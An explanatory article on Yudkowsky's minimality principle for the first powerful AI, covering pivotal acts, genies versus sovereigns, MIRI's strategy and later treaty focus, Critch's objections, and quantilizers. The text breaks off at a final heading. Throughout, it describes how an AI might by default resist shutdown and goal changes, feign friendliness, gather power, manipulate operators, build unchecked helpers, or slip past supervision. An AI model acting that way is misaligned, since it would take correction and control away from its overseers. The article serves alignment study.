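# The minimality principle: building the first aligned AI with only the abilities its task requires

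## Background: why the first powerful AI might be given a single task

The minimality principle is a rule for the developers of the first very powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has long warned that such an AI could kill everyone, set it out in 2017. Under this rule, the developers would give their AI one job, protecting the world from later AI systems, and would choose the way of doing it that requires the least dangerous thinking. The rule depends on a particular view of how powerful AI will arrive, and it uses terms that a fairly small group of researchers developed over about twenty years.

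### General AI, and where it stands

The AI in question is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can learn and reason across most domains as people can. The field has not agreed on a more precise definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% using the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition and several rivals because, it argues, human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It favours judging a system by how fast it adapts to new tasks. The rough definition is enough for the minimality principle, which concerns what an AI could do to the world, regardless of its test scores.

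In late 2026, the strongest AI systems are general-purpose. The same language model can write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. The leading models increasingly work as agents, alone or in large teams, using tools to carry out long tasks autonomously. In February, the second International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found rapid improvement in general-purpose AI, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation, according to PR Newswire (2026). AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does much of their research, including research on better AI.

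### Why very different goals lead to similar behaviour

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend and nothing else that is harmful. Even an AI with a harmless goal might cause harm. The main reason to think so is instrumental convergence, the observation that agents with very different goals have reason to take many of the same intermediate steps.

*Instrumental convergence*, an entry on Arbital, the alignment reference site that Yudkowsky helped found, introduces the idea with a visitor to a distant planet who finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. The visitor doesn't know what the structure makes, but can safely guess that somebody built it for a purpose, because moving matter and energy efficiently helps with almost any purpose.

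The idea has a semi-formal version too. Let a utility function U be a rule that scores outcomes, and suppose that an agent always picks the policy π with the highest expected score, E[U | π]. A class of strategies is instrumentally convergent if, for the great majority of simple utility functions, the best policy falls inside that class. As a rough test, one could take every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long that works as a utility function, and ask whether the claim holds for at least 90% of them. (The 90% is arbitrary, and nobody is going to run the test; it is there to pin down what "most goals" means.)

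Gathering resources is the standard example. An AI that maximised the number of paperclips or diamonds could make more of them with more matter and energy. Even an AI whose only goal was to keep a button pressed for as long as possible could raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 by using up one more star. Other commonly listed strategies, following Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, are self-preservation, protecting one's present goals from change, and improving one's own thinking. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft philosophy paper, illustrates the reasoning with an imagined agent, Sia, who is more likely to achieve her ends, whatever they are, if she stays alive and keeps her desires. Bostrom combined this with a second thesis, that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and concluded that the default result of building a superintelligence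 is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as final.

By default, a capable AI that understood its situation would have reason to avoid shutdown, resist changes to its goals, and look friendly whether or not it was. Patching these behaviours one at a time may not work. For example, if developers add a term to the AI's goals that requires it to have an off-switch, it may keep the switch but build helpers that have none.

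Under this claim, an AI could seek power without having a separate drive for it, just as people buy plane tickets because they want to go somewhere. The pressure to gain power arises only if the AI grasps something like "I achieve more when I run on more computers", or if its training reinforces the same behaviour by accident.

The claim is about most goals, and it has exceptions. Arbital describes an AI that has a penalty for side effects and whose goals can be satisfied by a bounded effort within a bounded region of space and time. That AI might gather only the minimum its task requires. But its developers would have to engineer both properties deliberately, and wherever they failed, the AI would by default gather more.

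### The first developer and the ones behind it

Yudkowsky expects the first developer to build AGI to have only a short lead. In 2021 he guessed that, in a good case, only a very few groups would have the technology for the first three months to two years. Chips are widely available, algorithms keep improving, and researchers publish what they find, so AGI comes within reach of groups with less and less computing power. The first group may have the sense not to run its system at a dangerous strength, but on this view another group eventually will, and a single group doing so is enough to cause a catastrophe.

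Caution by the leading developer is therefore not enough. A developer that built a weak, perfectly safe AI and then stopped would not have prevented the group six months behind from building a dangerous one.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, use the term "acute risk period" for the time during which some developer could destroy the world soon after learning to build AGI. (The LessWrong wiki's entry *acute risk period* uses the term more broadly, to include nuclear war and anything else that could destroy civilisation.) In its fundraising post, MIRI (2017) argued that humanity must end this period before trying to settle its long-run future. People who make irreversible decisions under severe time pressure will probably make catastrophic mistakes, so humanity first needs time to think in stable conditions, which it cannot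 have while the next AGI project might kill everyone. MIRI also expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the danger. If that is right, somebody has to use an early AGI to protect the world from later ones.

An action of this kind, which powerful AI makes possible and which stops later AI systems from destroying the world, is called a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly, as any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, researchers reserve it for events that secure a good outcome or make one much more likely. They deliberately keep the meaning narrow because nearly everything would qualify under a loose definition, and people whose projects turn out to matter less than they had hoped will be tempted to argue that their work is still "relevant" through some long chain of causes.

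The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. Most achievements, even impressive ones, are ordinary cards. The entry lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis among the events that would not be pivotal. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the game would still be undecided.

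In the usual example of a pivotal act, people order an AGI to design or build molecular-scale machines that let them do something nobody could do before. In one version on Arbital, the AI uses such machines to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would then have about 27 years of working time per calendar day to spend on the alignment problem. They might still fail to solve it, but they would no longer be racing anybody. Yudkowsky's usual example is self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs, and do nothing else. He uses it to convey how much power a pivotal act takes. He does not propose doing it, and he thinks easier acts exist.

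Safe AI systems are easy to think of if they don't need power on that scale. Arbital discusses one that can only produce proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. A computer checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. That system would be very hard for a hostile AI to abuse, but nobody has found a way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable. The central problem for anyone who hopes to limit an AI is therefore to find a pivotal act that requires so few abilities that an AI with only those abilities would be much safer to build.

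### Sovereigns and genies

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI systems by how they would act in the world. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the main types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue goals that may extend far into the future.

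The genie is the type of AI that matters most for pivotal acts. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* uses the term "task-directed AGI" for an AI that follows a series of orders from people, each of which can be completed with a bounded amount of effort and resources. Extra effort must not keep raising the AI's score. If somebody asks for one pink car, the AI paints one car pink and stops, whereas an AI that maximised its car-painting score would go on to fill the universe with pink cars.

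The entry gives several reasons why such an AI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can consult its users before and during a task, at least when it recognises an ambiguity, and its tasks come to an end. It also does not need to be as powerful as possible. A sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit, but developers could in principle keep a task-directed AGI at the level of ability its tasks require, if they can solve the safety problems this involves.

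It is hard to explain "cure cancer" to an AI in a way that keeps it from killing the patients or causing some other disaster. It is probably harder to give it a complete and correct account of everything that is good, which a sovereign would need because nobody could correct it afterwards. The entry's estimate is that building a task-directed AI instead might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

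The obvious drawback is moral hazard. Whoever gives the orders holds enormous power for as long as the AI is in use, and may be tempted to misuse that power. With a sovereign, the temptation arises mainly during development, when the programmers may not yet have any special power over other people.

Bostrom was more cautious and did not think it obvious how the types ranked in safety. He thought the line between genies and sovereigns was a fine one and noted that each type could more or less imitate the others. *Superintelligence 15* also questions how much it helps for a genie to describe its plan to people before acting. The plan may be vast and the description has to be short, so the genie must choose which details to mention. If it is wrong about what people value and doesn't know it, it may well leave out the detail that would have made them refuse. Waiting for human consent is also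 slow, perhaps too slow for supervised systems to compete with ones that act alone.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, pressed the objection about speed in the comments under the Arbital entry. He argued that a genie needs a human for every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. He compared it with a near-copy that consults its user only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the user would have said. He expected most of this AI's wrong predictions to be harmless, because even a crude model of a person can predict that they would not give an order that leads to their own death. He also doubted that an AI could carry out instructions well without being good at predicting the person who gave them.

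Yudkowsky disagreed. He thought it was plausibly a lot easier to build a cautious AI that makes a burrito while keeping its side effects small than to build one that correctly predicts what people would think about the long-run impact of AI burrito-making on society. He gave better than even odds that a sovereign would be much harder to build than this kind of genie. He also gave some probability to nearly all of the difficulty being in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, in which case a sovereign would be only about 1% harder.

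## Yudkowsky's principle and MIRI's plan for a minimal aligned AGI

Choosing to build a genie rather than a sovereign doesn't settle which task it should have or how capable it should be. In the Arbital entry *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that the developers of the first AGI would be in such a dangerous position that making the AI slightly more powerful would make it slightly more dangerous. He concluded that they should have it carry out the least dangerous plan that would prevent the AGIs close behind it from destroying the world six months later.

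### Which plan is least dangerous

Yudkowsky ranks such plans by the thinking, or "cognition", that each requires from the AI. His ranking can differ from that of most people, who would rank the plans by their physical steps. Judged that way, releasing self-copying machines into the open air sounds far riskier than asking an AI to write research papers.

Yudkowsky gave an example in September 2021, in an online discussion with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Ngo proposed a pivotal act in which an AI makes progress on the alignment problem faster than people can. In the transcript, Yudkowsky replies that this would be more dangerous than having an AI engineer nanosystems (molecular-scale machines), because an AI that solved alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Those two subjects presumably worry him because an AI that is good at writing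 AI code could make itself or a successor more powerful, and one that understands people well could manipulate its operators. Designing nanosystems requires deep knowledge of physics and chemistry, which Yudkowsky also called lethally dangerous, but less so.

Ngo wondered whether research was safer because it means solving intellectual problems rather than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI affects the world, whatever its developers call the task. He thought the danger comes when a powerful mind has to think about subjects where harmful strategies are easy to find. He guessed that the first alignment method to work in practice, if there ever is one, would be about 98% keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it doesn't need. The other 2% would be letting it think about a dangerous topic it does need while preventing it from coming up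 with a strategy there that kills everyone.

### Fewer dangerous thoughts inside the AI

The 2017 entry applies the same rule to the AI's own thinking. If a kind of thought is dangerous but sometimes necessary, the AI should have it as few times as possible. Yudkowsky's example is searching every domain at once for strategies to reach a goal.

Suppose an AI has to make a chemical reaction run faster. If it searches only within chemistry, it will consider catalysts, temperatures and pressures. Without that limit, it may also consider taking over more computers to simulate the reaction, persuading the laboratory staff to skip a safety check, or tampering with the instrument that measures the reaction's speed. Because of instrumental convergence, a wide enough search will find options like these whatever the goal.

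Yudkowsky suggested a design in which most routine operations search within one domain. Searches across all domains would be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to explicitly permit each one. Operators would check the results before the AI went any further.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much limiting unrestricted searches might help. If each search had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in disaster, independently of the others, an AI that ran 10,000 of them would have about a 63% chance of disaster. With ten searches, the chance would be about 0.1%. But the searches may well not be independent. If the AI has a harmful goal and is waiting for an opportunity, the first unrestricted search may be enough to cause disaster, and the permission and checking would then matter far more than the number of searches. The checking also has to work on plans that the operators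 could not have devised themselves.

The entry contains no definition of dangerous cognition, no way of measuring it, and no account of where one domain ends and the next begins. Yudkowsky listed three ideas that follow from the principle: task-directed AGI, "taskishness" (having goals that a bounded effort can fully achieve), and "mild optimization", which concerns how hard an AI searches for better solutions.

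### MIRI's chain of steps

Some weeks after Yudkowsky last edited the entry, MIRI gave the idea a place in a larger strategy. Its fundraising post of December 2017 starts with a good long-run future, asks for the likeliest way to get there, and repeats the question until it arrives at something people can do today. The result is a chain of eight steps, which starts at the far end:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be for all sentient beings, and brings it about.
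2. To do that well, it first needs a stable period in which to gain knowledge and better judgement.
3. To have a stable period, somebody must first end the acute risk period.
4. They do this with a technology that reduces the risk.
5. Task-directed AGI systems develop the technology by automating a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
6. For this, developers build a minimal aligned AGI, one with the bare minimum of capabilities for ending the acute risk period.
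7. They succeed because (a) a well-run project has a technological lead and (b) its developers understand how their system works.
8. That understanding is possible because leading researchers steered the field early on towards kinds of AGI that are easier to understand and align.

According to MIRI, the project would need a large enough lead for its developers to spend substantial time on safety. It would also need strong security, secrecy about its research, enough resources, a heavy emphasis on alignment, "trustworthy command" and a commitment to the common good. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained the last two in a discussion under *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. Trustworthy command means that everyone in charge understands how hard and dangerous alignment is, and that non-technical leaders cannot interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abort the project.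 Commitment to the common good means caring about both people alive today and the very long run, and having enough humility not to act on every idea that sounds good.

The developers would also have to know what problem each part of the system was working on and how the parts interacted. MIRI compared this to secure software, whose designers can give a simple account of why it has no unforeseen weaknesses. The developers would change the system only in ways that left them able to give such an account.

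MIRI said in 2017 that it knew of no project meeting all these conditions. It also expected that most kinds of AGI would be impossible to align after the fact without a delay of several years. The chain was its "mainline" scenario, the most plausible story it could find in which things go well, but it thought some less likely paths deserved resources too.

Bensinger wrote his post because people had misread the chain in two ways. Some took it for MIRI's own plan to build an AGI. MIRI was working only on the eighth step, trying to clear up basic confusions about reasoning and decision-making so that future developers could choose better designs. Others read "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little safety work as possible before deploying. MIRI held that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system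 for safety, and keep its abilities to a minimum. A good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turned out much smarter than its developers intended.

A commenter asked whether developers who knew of an unsolved problem that would appear at a certain level of intelligence could simply run the system well below that level. The reply was that anyone who had to rely heavily on this with a first AGI would probably be in a really bad position. A more promising system would not search for solutions to problems its developers did not want solved, which is very different from searching for them and failing because it has too little hardware.

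### The argument as premises

Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI wrote the case out as a formal argument, but it can take roughly this form:

1. Soon after the first AGI, other developers will be able to build AGIs that destroy the world, and one of them will do so unless somebody prevents it.
2. Nobody can prevent it in time without help from a powerful AI.
3. Several plans would be enough to prevent it, and they require different kinds of thinking from the AI.
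4. Each additional dangerous ability or kind of thinking raises the chance of disaster.
5. Developers can build an AI that has what one plan requires and lacks the rest, or at least does not use it.
6. Developers can tell in advance which plan requires the least dangerous thinking.

If all six are true, the first AGI should carry out the sufficient plan that requires the least dangerous thinking, with only the abilities that this plan needs.

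The claim that some later AGI would destroy the world assumes that attack is easier than defence. A commenter under one of Andrew Critch's essays on pivotal acts questioned this, suggesting that a leading project with a safe AI might protect people by developing vaccines, deterring attackers and helping others to cooperate. The project's lead might also grow as it profited from its technology. The commenter conceded that this argument has a large gap, because safety work takes time and money, so less cautious projects might overtake the safe one.

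Whether anybody can stop these projects without a powerful AI is mostly a political question. In 2017 MIRI thought nobody could, and it has since changed its strategy.

Little public evidence exists about the range of sufficient plans. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had in mind an act that would be easier to align than melting all GPUs, but that was also far outside what is politically acceptable. He did not say what it was, so nobody else can check how many abilities it needs.

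#### How risks add up

Bensinger's reason for thinking that fewer abilities are safer is that each one a developer has to align brings extra difficulty and more points of failure. A simple example (with invented numbers) shows how this works. Suppose plan A needs an AI with three abilities: writing AI code, predicting people and designing machines. Each has a 5% chance of leading to disaster, independently of the other two. The chance that all three go well is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, which leaves a risk of about 14%. Plan B needs only the ability to design machines, so its risk is 5%. Plan B is the safer choice even if it involves releasing those machines all over the world and plan A produces nothing but documents. (The 5% has to include the chance that the machines themselves go wrong.)

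In general, if n abilities each carry an independent risk p, their combined risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. But if all three abilities would lead to disaster in the same circumstances, for instance because the AI has one harmful goal that it would pursue by any means, plan A also has a risk of 5%, and removing two abilities does not reduce it. Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the whole alignment method fails, and each ability adds a separate risk of about 1%. Plan B then still has a risk of about 5%, and plan A has a risk of about 7%. Minimality helps most when different abilities fail for different reasons. Yudkowsky expects one deep failure, an AI with the wrong goals, to cause many of the others, which makes the formula for independent risks less applicable.

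Danger may also rise sharply once an AI's abilities pass some threshold. Suppose that any AI able to design nanosystems could also overpower humanity, and that developers have a 90% chance of getting its goals fatally wrong. Adding two more abilities, each with an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, would raise the total risk to about 91%. Leaving them out would therefore raise the chance of survival only from about 9% to 10%. That is still a real gain when everyone's life is at stake, but reducing the 90% risk could help much more.

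A threshold can also make minimality more valuable. If an AI could take over only by combining engineering, persuasion and AI programming, each ability might be fairly safe alone but deadly with the other two. If nobody knows where the threshold is, a developer who stays as far below it as the task allows at least has some margin for error.

#### Whether abilities come apart

Yudkowsky himself has given one of the strongest reasons to doubt that developers can leave abilities out. He told Ngo that nobody could build a system that is very good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have so much in common that any training process that produces one ability also produces the other. He thought people routinely underestimate these overlaps because they don't know what the abilities share. Humans can design cars, for example, even though they never evolved a brain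 region for it. He also pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had generalised more widely from a simple design than even he had argued it should.

Ngo believed that an AI trained only to prove theorems could become far better at it than people without having any goals about the world. He took GPT-3 as some evidence for this, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without behaving much like an agent. Yudkowsky replied that people prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they developed for making stone tools and dealing with one another, so an AI with deep mathematical ability might gain those other abilities too. But he thought a shallow AI that had memorised vast numbers of proof patterns might safely prove one theorem slightly beyond human reach, if that were enough to save the world. He also thought that an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably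 not destroy the world if it were at the level of a "village idiot", but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

This contradicts his own principle less than it may seem to. In the red car example, he thought it might be possible to build a system that could drive blue cars but refused to. Minimality would then mostly limit what the AI thinks about and does, and only partly what it could do. That is weaker protection, because an AI that could model its operators but doesn't is safe only while whatever stops it keeps working.

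Overlaps of this kind also make plans hard to rank. If people tend to underestimate how much two abilities overlap, developers may choose a plan that looks narrow but isn't. This is one reason MIRI wanted developers to understand their system's inner workings before relying on any limit.

### Is any sufficient act safe?

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that even a minimal AI would be powerful enough to do great harm, in a passage that the AI researcher Critch quotes with approval in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). Yudkowsky said that nobody had found a "pivotal weak act", one that an AI could carry out while being too weak to be dangerous, because none exists. Rival developers do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who would like to stop them. If existing means were enough, somebody could use them today. The AI therefore has to work out things that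 its operators could not, and he thought any AI able to do this would not be too weak to be dangerous. A language model that posted well-informed arguments on Twitter would be safe enough, but it wouldn't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

If he is right, minimality cannot make the first AGI safe but can still make it less dangerous, which is all the 2017 entry claimed. Developers cannot use minimality to avoid the alignment problem, and its benefit may be closer to that in the 90% example than to that in the 5% example.

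His claim rests partly on a failed search, and it's hard to know how thorough it was. A commenter who defended pivotal acts under Critch's essay thought there had been little serious analysis of the possible paths. How much the AI has to do also depends on what people can achieve by other means. Another commenter, under an earlier essay of Critch's, said that a group with less political ability needs more technical ability, and the reverse. The same person wanted potentially dangerous AIs to be as weak as possible while still doing the job, just as a phone app should have as few permissions as is practical. On this view there is no single minimum, since a coalition of governments that already controlled the supply of AI chips would need much less from its AI than a company acting alone.

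### Critch's objection to planning a pivotal act

Critch's earlier essay, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), argues that a plan can do harm long before anyone carries it out. He considers an organisation that intends to use its AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, for example by hacking competitors, destroying their hardware, running mass media campaigns against them or threatening them. Such an organisation would have to hire people willing to take an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. Outsiders would distrust it, and as it grew, its own staff would come to distrust one another. Once it had a powerful technology, it would be under pressure to use it before others could defend themselves. Other companies would learn of the intention, partly from people who changed jobs, and would fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder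 and take more risks.

Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denies that the first developer should therefore stop the others by itself. He thinks that well before AGI, a company will probably have surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help to bring in regulation. He supports humanity developing ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but doesn't want AGI developers to plan this. His follow-up essay proposes that many states and companies each bring about part of the change, which he calls a pivotal process. He accepts Yudkowsky's claim about weak acts, and opposes unilateral acts partly because it is dangerous to have one actor do everything.

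Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Critch had imagined a worldwide network that would detect rogue AI systems and shut them down. Yudkowsky asked who would run it, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused to take part. Others doubted that anyone could persuade institutions such as the United Nations to act. The commenter who defended pivotal acts distinguished between a project that is unlikely to cause a disaster and one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. Extra partners and procedures might make a cautious project less likely to cause a disaster, but slow it so much that a reckless project finishes first.

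The two sides disagreed mainly about how governments would behave, and neither had much evidence about that. Critch's objection does create a difficulty for minimality, though. Persuading people or helping governments reach an agreement is politically mild, but an AI would need to understand people in depth to do it well. Attacking hardware with tiny machines requires much less of that understanding, but it looks like an act of war. Choosing the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking may therefore lead developers towards the kind of act that would most alarm everyone else. MIRI's conditions add to the problem, since competitors would have most reason to fear a secretive project with a large lead. A coalition of states could build a minimal AGI openly, which would answer much of Critch's objection, but the coalition would have to be formed first.

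### Building a minimal system in order to learn

Some people accept minimality but reject the pivotal act as the task. They would build the least dangerous AGI that developers can meaningfully align, and use it to learn how to align a stronger one. It would not have to protect the world. They think an AGI built for a pivotal act might not shut down afterwards. Even if it did, the act would enrage everyone else, and the AGI's creators might have to switch it on again to defend themselves. The creators could end up ruling the world by force because nobody regarded them as legitimate.

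The usual reply is that a developer with a safe research system has done nothing about the group six months behind. The strength of this reply depends on the length of the lead. Six months may be too short to use the lessons of a first system to build a much stronger one, while ten years might be plenty. If governments had stopped all other AGI projects, the reply would lose most of its force, and a minimal research system would look like a sensible first step. The developer would still have to decide what the system should work on. A system that does alignment research itself needs the knowledge of AI and of people that Yudkowsky most wanted to leave out, while one built for people to study may need much less.

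### What became of MIRI's programme

For three years MIRI put much of its effort into the eighth step of its chain. It looked for new foundations for AI that would be transparent and alignable from the start, without relying on gradient descent, the training method behind nearly all modern AI systems. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that this work had made limited progress. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The work was also too slow, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some of the staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the research.

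Meanwhile, the field moved away from the detailed understanding that MIRI had wanted developers of a minimal AGI to have. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, observed that developers now grow AI systems rather than craft them, and that this leaves even less reason for confidence than if they understood every part.

According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, believing that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It turned to alignment in about 2003, when Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong. In 2023 it changed course again and made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI its main goal. Until then it had placed more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI, even with so little technical progress, because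 an agreement would so obviously be hard to reach and enforce. It changed its mind as its hope for a technical solution fell and as the public and policymakers proved more receptive to warnings than it had expected. It still thought the policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but rated it above every other plan it knew of.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed with the new priorities. She wrote in a note to the update that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that technical work to support safety standards would do more than public campaigning. Soares and Yudkowsky had moved further from the 2017 chain than MIRI's official position had. They now thought that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. In their view, people should first find ways to enhance human cognition, for example by running human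 minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

The change is clearest in MIRI's view of a single leading project. In 2017 its favoured scenario depended on one project having a technological edge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares several futures, including one in which a country builds advanced AI and uses it to take unilateral control of AI development worldwide. The team judged that all but one of these futures carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In the exception, countries build the capacity to halt dangerous AI development and agree to use it. In November 2025 the team published an example of such an agreement, which would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. MIRI was still pursuing this strategy in October 2026, when it updated a memo that collects Chinese statements in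 favour of international cooperation on AI.

MIRI still largely accepts the first three steps of the 2017 chain. It still wants to end the acute risk period so that humanity has time to think, but it now hopes to do this through a treaty instead of a minimal aligned AGI.

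## Limiting how hard an AI searches: quantilizers and the question of what to minimise

A developer following the minimality principle would first have to decide what to minimise. In the 2017 entry, Yudkowsky mentions the AI's power, the range of subjects in which it looks for plans, and how often it has dangerous thoughts. Reducing one of these can increase another.

### What a developer could keep small

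There are at least six candidates. Take an AI whose task is to make a chemical reaction run faster.

- Developers could limit its general ability, using the weakest system that can still do the job. (For language models, one proposed measure is the rank of the weight matrices, roughly how many independent directions the model's layers can work with.)
- They could limit its knowledge of particular domains, so that it knows chemistry but little about people or computers, for instance by removing those subjects from its training data.
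- They could limit the breadth of its search. The AI might know a lot about people but look for plans only within chemistry.
- They could limit the intensity of its search. It would accept a catalyst that doubles the speed and not hunt for the best catalyst in existence.
- They could limit the number of dangerous thoughts, such as searches across every domain, and leave the rest of its thinking alone.
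- They could limit its understanding of itself, so that it doesn't know it is a program on a computer that somebody can switch off.

Self-understanding is the least obvious candidate. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a proposal posted for discussion, describes an AI that learns to predict missing pieces of internet data and has no concept of "me" in its model of the world. To find a cure for cancer, its users would ask for the least improbable story in which somebody discovers one in the next ten years, then try the treatment themselves. An AI that doesn't know it exists would have no reason to protect itself or manipulate anybody. One commenter agreed that such an AI would probably be safe in this respect but thought nobody had any idea how to build it, because a system that predicts the world well has reason to work out that it is part of that world. The author then withdrew one of the proposal's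 three examples. Another commenter pointed out that evolution has no self-awareness and still does things that look like preserving itself and acquiring resources.

The clearest conflict is between minimising knowledge and minimising search. Suppose only one of a billion possible compounds would speed up the reaction enough. An AI that knew no chemistry might have to test all of them, while one whose knowledge ruled out all but a thousand would have to test at most a thousand. Measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of options, finding the compound takes about 30 bits. In the second case, knowledge supplies 20 of them and search supplies the other 10. Removing that knowledge while keeping the task makes the AI search a million times harder, and a harder search is more likely to turn up something nobody intended. Ignorance is dangerous in other ways too, because an AI that knows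 nothing about human bodies can't tell if its faster reaction gives off a poisonous gas.

Computing power can make up for other limits in the same way. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a first pivotal AI that runs on algorithms people understand and does not extensively modify itself. It might instead get its advantage from a very large cluster of computers. People could monitor its thinking more easily, but it would have a great deal of raw power. Nobody knows whether such an AI could reach a pivotal level of ability first, since that depends on how much its rivals would gain from self-modification.

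An AI can also minimise one quantity so hard that it becomes dangerous in another way. Arbital's *Mild optimization* considers an AI that paints a car pink while keeping its side effects as small as possible. The AI would search through strange and extreme options to reduce the twentieth decimal place of its impact, and such an intense search would tend to find any flaw in the developers' definition of a side effect. The developers want an AI that gets its impact fairly low and then stops trying to reduce it.

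Two developers could therefore both follow the principle and build very different AIs, one that knows little but searches hard for the best plan, and another that knows a lot but stops at a plan that is good enough. Yudkowsky's entry gives no rule for choosing between them.

### Two obstacles to limiting a general system

A limit is appealing because it lets developers avoid running a dangerous search, so they don't have to make sure the search returns a safe answer. Arbital's *Limited AGI* gives two reasons why this is harder than it looks.

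One is instrumental convergence. The pressure to gain ability and resources arises in many parts of the AI's thinking, and developers would have to remove it from all of them. People can't rewrite their own brains, for instance, but they changed how they do arithmetic by building calculators. An AI that can't modify itself might likewise write an outside program to think for it. Arbital suggests that constant supervision might catch most such attempts but miss some.

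The other obstacle is that a general AI has no separate module for each subject, so there is no "thinking about planes" module that developers could make weaker than a "thinking about cars" module. This is the problem behind Yudkowsky's red and blue cars. Arbital also mentions the popular suggestion of limiting an AI's ambitions by removing its "drive" or "emotion", which assumes a part that may not exist. Developers need to know how the system divides up its work to know which limits are easy to impose.

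Search intensity avoids much of the trouble with modules, because it concerns how the AI chooses among options on any subject. It is also comparatively easy to express mathematically. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), for example, models a trained agent by its goal, a starting distribution over states of the world, and a single number for its optimising power. Alignment researchers call limiting this quantity "mild optimisation".

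### Why a threshold does not keep an AI mild

An obvious way to limit how hard an AI searches is to let it stop when it finds a good enough plan. Such an agent, called a satisficer, might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of painting one car pink.

A satisficer also accepts a plan with a 99.999999% chance of success. Arbital points out that this could include a plan in which the AI rewrites itself as a maximiser, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring option, or builds a maximiser to do the work. Satisficing allows the AI to remain a satisficer but doesn't require it to. Measuring effort doesn't clearly help, because building a second AI may be the way to get a hard job done that takes the least effort.

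Arbital's *Other-izing* describes a similar weakness in an agent that keeps its current plan until it finds a better one, since the agent may count becoming a maximiser as a better plan. It leaves open how to design a method of choosing plans that an AI with limited computing power could use and that would not replace itself with one that searches harder. Ideally, developers could also adjust the method's strength.

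### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a partial answer in 2015. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduces the work, Taylor was concerned with goals that leave out something the operators care about. An AI told to win money on the stock market might cause a crash, because nobody had told it that crashes matter. Taylor's quantilizer chooses an action in four steps:

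1. It starts from a base distribution, which gives a probability to every available action. This might be how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. It ranks the actions by expected utility, meaning how well each should do on the goal the developers wrote down.
3. It keeps the best-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and drops the rest.
4. It picks one of those at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

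With q at 100%, the AI imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, the AI approaches a maximiser limited to actions in the base distribution. At 10%, it acts like a person on one of their better days, as measured by the written goal.

If people very rarely respond to a request by building a maximiser, a quantilizer based on human behaviour will rarely do so either. That is its main advantage over a satisficer, which rates building a maximiser as highly as any other plan that meets its threshold.

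#### The bound on harm

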